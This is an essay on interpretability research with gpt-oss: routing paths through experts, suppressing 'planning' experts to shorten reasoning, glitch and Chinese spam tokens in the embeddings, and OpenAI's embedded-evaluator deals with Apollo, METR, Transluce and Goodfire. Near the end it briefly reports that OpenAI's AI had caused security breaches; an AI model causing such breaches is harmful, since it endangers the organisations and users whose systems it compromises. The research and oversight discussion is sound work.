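Ye and colleagues ran about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish through gpt-oss-20b. They recorded the top-ranked expert for each token at layers 8 to 16 and grouped the tokens that had the same sequence of experts. One group contained the English word "overseas" and two Chinese words for it. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar", the Spanish word for fat and a Chinese term for blood lipids.

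Nine layers with 32 experts each allow about 35 trillion paths, so tokens that share a path would probably have a lot in common even if each choice of expert were crude. A better test is whether routing groups tokens by meaning rather than spelling. To check this, the team sorted the visible parts into 32 clusters at each layer, did the same for the invisible parts, and grouped tokens that fell into the same clusters at all nine layers.

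At least 95% of the groups made sense, whether they were based on the part of the vector that the router can use (the visible part) or the part it can't (the invisible part). But ten tokens sampled from a group based on the invisible part were nearly always the same token repeated. They included 1.1 different tokens on average, compared with 4.3 for groups based on the visible part. The visible part therefore brings together different words with related meanings.

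This is good evidence about the visible part but weaker evidence about the paths themselves. For the real paths, Ye and colleagues give examples and report thousands of similar groups, but they don't say what share of all paths is coherent. They also follow only one of the four experts that process each token. Still, studying paths is a plausible next step from RouterInterp, and Lasy and colleagues themselves suggest that sequences of experts may be easier to interpret than single experts.

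### Planning experts and the length of reasoning

The experiments so far use ordinary text. In *Routes of Reasoning*, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026) looked at experts while models worked through problems. They had GPT-5.5 label each sentence or clause of the reasoning as planning, carrying out a step, restating, recalling a fact, checking or concluding. They then looked for experts that the router picks more often in one of these categories than overall.

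In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the researchers found that router scores reveal the kind of sentence about as well as the residual stream does. They did not report this test for gpt-oss, but they did change the routing in gpt-oss-120b. To suppress an expert, they lowered its score below every other expert's so the router would not pick it. They used separate practice problems to choose which experts to change. For all four models in the study, every set they chose suppressed planning experts, though some sets also changed experts linked to other behaviours.

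For gpt-oss-120b, the table compares the results with those of a system prompt asking the model to reason concisely. Accuracy changes are in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Tokens, changed routing | Accuracy, changed routing | Tokens, prompt | Accuracy, prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | −33.3% | +1.1 | −30.3% | −0.3 |
| AIME 2026 (harder mathematics) | −30.9% | +3.3 | −10.0% | −5.4 |
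| GPQA-Diamond (science) | −37.6% | +0.5 | −13.2% | +0.5 |
| AICrypto (cryptography) | −56.0% | +0.5 | −19.5% | 0.0 |

On MATH500, the prompt saves nearly as many tokens as changing the routing does, but on the other three benchmarks changing the routing saves about three times as many. Across the four models and four benchmarks, suppressing a random set of experts of the same size made the output longer in 14 of 16 cases. This is causal evidence that the selected experts affect how long gpt-oss-120b reasons.

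It is less clear why suppressing planning doesn't hurt. The team's explanation is that models often reach an answer early and then keep planning new ways to check it. In Qwen3.6, suppressing the planning experts only after the first answer produced the whole saving, and the model's next plan was more often to finish than to try another approach. The same may be true of gpt-oss-120b, but the team traced the mechanism only in Qwen models. GPT-5.5's labels are also uncertain, because the team did not check them against people's judgements, and a sentence such as "let me check that again" could count as either planning or checking.

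If the experts in gpt-oss-120b are as mixed in function as those in gpt-oss-20b, suppressing the ones associated with planning should disrupt other functions too. Accuracy held up on all four benchmarks, but these consist of technical problems with definite answers and would not have revealed damage to the model's writing or its handling of other languages.

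## Do findings about gpt-oss apply to OpenAI's closed models?

Broad findings about gpt-oss may well apply to OpenAI's closed models, but specific ones need checking, and only OpenAI and people it gives access can examine those models' internals. The most direct comparison so far, by Lennart Finke in September 2025, covers how gpt-oss and GPT-5 handle a few dozen odd tokens. Of the 49 tokens listed, gpt-oss-120b never identified 26, and GPT-5 identified 11 of those 26 at least once.

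### What the models share

The gpt-oss tokenizer extends the one OpenAI uses for GPT-4o and o4-mini, a small reasoning model, so all of these models split ordinary text into the same tokens. OpenAI also taught gpt-oss to reason with reinforcement learning techniques similar to those it used for o3, a stronger reasoning model. OpenAI says these techniques gave gpt-oss a personality like that of the models in ChatGPT. It also reused GPT-4o's filter for hazardous training data. On OpenAI's main reasoning and coding tests, gpt-oss-120b scores close to o4-mini.

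These links matter most for findings about reasoning. If reinforcement learning causes gpt-oss-120b to plan more than it needs to, o3 may do so too. But researchers shortened gpt-oss-120b's reasoning by suppressing experts, and OpenAI has not published o3's architecture. If o3 has no experts, researchers would need another way to test whether it also plans too much.

Some findings carry over even between models that were trained separately. The persona features that OpenAI found in GPT-4o had counterparts in Llama and Qwen, which other companies trained. Because the pattern is this general, it would probably appear in OpenAI's newer models too, although researchers would have to find the direction of each feature again in every model.

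### What differs

gpt-oss-120b uses only 5.1 billion parameters per token. OpenAI does not disclose the size of its closed models, but at least o3 seems to contain more knowledge. On a knowledge test in 14 languages, gpt-oss-120b averages 81.3% and o3 averages 88.8%. In Yoruba, the scores are 62.4% and 78.0%. A model that contains more knowledge probably represents more concepts, so a list of features from gpt-oss would be incomplete for o3 even if every feature on it applied. The gpt-oss models also process only text, whereas GPT-4o and o3 accept images.

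OpenAI does not name the sources of gpt-oss's training text, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it the closed models share. The gpt-oss models have a knowledge cutoff of June 2024, and OpenAI released GPT-5 two days after releasing them. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, assessed GPT-5.6 in July 2026, and the first GPT-6 models followed that autumn, so even a close match between gpt-oss and o3 would be weak evidence about GPT-6.

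### Odd tokens in the embeddings

Finke used the gpt-oss weights to look for glitch tokens, which a model handles oddly because they were rare or absent in its training data. When Finke asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it replied with a Malayalam word meaning "people". GPT-5 had apparently learned roughly what the token means but not how to write it.

Glitch tokens can arise when a developer builds the tokenizer from one body of text and trains the model on another. The tokenizer gives frequent strings their own tokens, so a phrase that spammers repeat thousands of times can get its own token but hardly appear in the training text.

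Each token enters gpt-oss as an embedding, a learned vector of 2,880 numbers. Finke measured the length, or L2 norm, of every embedding, apparently in gpt-oss-120b:

‖e‖ = √(e₁² + e₂² + … + e₂₈₈₀²)

A three-number embedding of (1, 2, 2), for example, has a length of √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3.

About 936 of the 201,088 tokens have lengths close to 2. They are reserved special tokens, some single bytes and one garbled string. Eleven of the bytes cannot occur in valid UTF-8, the standard encoding for text, so they probably did not appear in the training data.

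The longest English embeddings belong to common words and to words from code and reasoning, such as "accordingly", with a length of 247, and "code", with 244. Among tokens with characters outside basic Latin, many of the longest embeddings belong to Chinese spam. A phrase meaning "only fine things here" has a length of 212, and one for an online lottery has 208. Others are names of adult websites.

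Finke had expected unused tokens to have short embeddings. These tokens in gpt-oss also lie far from the average of all embeddings, unlike the glitch tokens that Jessica Rumbelow found in GPT-2 and GPT-3, which lay close to it. So even a finding about OpenAI's earlier models did not carry over to gpt-oss.

### Does a short embedding mean an unused token?

Finke's explanation for the shortest embeddings was weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks parameters slightly at every step. If nothing else changes an embedding, its length after t steps is

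‖e_t‖ = (1 − ηλ)ᵗ ‖e_0‖

where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. Suppose each step shrinks the embedding by 0.001%. After 100,000 steps it has 37% of its original length, so an embedding that started at 5.4 ends at about 2. Finke suggested working backwards from the short embeddings to estimate how many steps OpenAI trained gpt-oss for, but that requires settings that OpenAI has not disclosed.

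However, developers often exempt embeddings from weight decay, as Andrej Karpathy does in minGPT, a small teaching version of GPT. If OpenAI did the same, the short embeddings may have kept their random starting values. Random starting values with a standard deviation of 0.037 would give an embedding a length of about 2 before any training. Finke corrected some translations after a reader complained, but does not appear to have answered this objection.

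On either account, training left these tokens alone, so Finke's main conclusion about them still holds, though the estimate of training steps does not. The objection also weakens one of Finke's explanations for why coding words have long embeddings, that OpenAI trained on code last while the other embeddings decayed.

The spam tokens are harder to explain. The parameter counts in OpenAI's model card indicate that gpt-oss has separate matrices for reading and predicting tokens. OpenAI gives a total of about 1.16 billion parameters for the two, which matches 2 × 201,088 × 2,880. With separate matrices, the embedding of a token that never occurs in the training text changes only through weight decay. The spam tokens' embeddings have lengths above 200, which suggests that these tokens occurred in training at least occasionally, unless OpenAI started from an earlier model's embeddings. It is still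 unclear why rare tokens would end up with such long embeddings.

### Do the models recognise the spam tokens?

Finke took the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest embeddings and asked five models to translate each one and name its language. Each model got four attempts per token, and "Japanese" also counted as correct because a few of the tokens could be either. Finke's published results have 49 entries:

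| Model | Right every time | Right one to three times | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18 | 12 | 19 |
| GPT-5 mini | 4 | 13 | 32 |
| GPT-5 nano | 8 | 13 | 28 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12 | 19 | 18 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 13 | 26 |

GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b often fail on the same tokens. gpt-oss-120b failed every time on 15 of the 19 tokens that GPT-5 never got right. But gpt-oss-120b is a poor guide to what GPT-5 can recognise, since GPT-5 was right every time on five of the 26 tokens that gpt-oss-120b always missed. The two gpt-oss models also differ. gpt-oss-20b identified the name of one adult website on all four attempts, as GPT-5 did, while gpt-oss-120b never did. With only four attempts, some of these differences may be chance.

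Finke concluded that the recognised strings were in the models' training data and that the others probably were not. The first conclusion is reasonable when a model identifies a string correctly every time, because the model receives each token as a single unit and has no spelling to work from. The second is weaker, because a string can evidently occur in training without the model learning what it means. None of the five models ever identified the lottery phrase with an embedding length of 208, yet that length suggests the phrase did occur in gpt-oss's training.

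As a control, Finke put the same questions to Anthropic's Claude 4, which always answered correctly. This confirms that the phrases can be translated, but Claude uses a different tokenizer, which probably splits each phrase into several familiar pieces. A better control would have been to test the same OpenAI models on Chinese tokens with ordinary embedding lengths. Without that, it is unclear whether a long embedding in gpt-oss predicts errors in GPT-5 or GPT-5 does just as badly on rare Chinese tokens in general.

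A model's ability to recognise a token also does not show where the training text containing it came from. Finke found that the recognised phrases tended to have more search hits on GitHub, a code-sharing site where some repositories contain spam and others list phrases for moderators to block. The rank correlation between search hits and correct answers was 0.448, where 1 means the rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. Finke acknowledged that phrases common on GitHub may simply be common everywhere. Chinese adult advertising also appears in pirated material, and people had already posted lists of GPT-4o's odd tokens on GitHub. The claim that GPT-5 trained on "phrases from adult websites" is therefore easy to misread, because the phrases do appear on such sites but OpenAI may have collected them elsewhere.

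The gpt-oss weights helped produce this result mainly by narrowing the search. Asking three GPT-5 models four times about each of 50 tokens takes 600 questions, while asking about all 200,000 would take 2.4 million. OpenAI had already published the tokenizer, and people had found Chinese spam in it more than a year earlier. Finke tested GPT-5 through the API, which did not require gpt-oss. The gpt-oss weights don't reveal any of GPT-5's own weights or activations, so a claim about GPT-5's features or routing would be much harder to check.

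### Goodfire's access to the closed models

In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire, the interpretability company that made an early autoencoder for gpt-oss-20b, will study the internals of OpenAI's own models.

According to OpenAI's description, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire will place interpretability researchers inside OpenAI and use its own platform to analyse the models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs and improve alignment. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements, but Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. The description does not name a model or set an end date.

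| | gpt-oss | Goodfire's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who may look inside | Anyone with suitable hardware | Goodfire's embedded researchers |
| Which models | Two models from August 2025 | OpenAI's internal models, unnamed |
| Who sets the scope | Each researcher | OpenAI and Goodfire, by agreement |
| Who may publish | Anyone | Goodfire, on terms not spelled out in the description |
| Who may repeat the work | Anyone | OpenAI, or others it admits |

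The other agreements give some idea of how tightly OpenAI may control such work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain publicly how the redactions affect its conclusions. METR can set its own priorities, but its first assessment covers a single training run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's alignment tests.

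In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that AI safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of that. In December, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, Apollo's head of research said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training." Goodfire's access may be wider or narrower, but a similar limit would restrict how far its findings apply to OpenAI's other models.

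Goodfire also has a closer business relationship with OpenAI than an independent assessor normally would. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, as staff tried to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. Mowshowitz relays a report that Goodfire turned down an acquisition, and thinks the new arrangement looks a lot like contract work. That description seems fair, since OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience. The work could still be excellent, but outsiders won't be able to rerun it.

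Goodfire is nevertheless well placed to test whether findings transfer. It could repeat a published gpt-oss experiment on one of OpenAI's current models, for example by checking whether planning and checking account for as much unnecessary reasoning in that model as they seem to in gpt-oss-120b. Publishing the result would help outside researchers judge their own work on gpt-oss without requiring OpenAI to release more weights. OpenAI's description of the project does not mention such a comparison.
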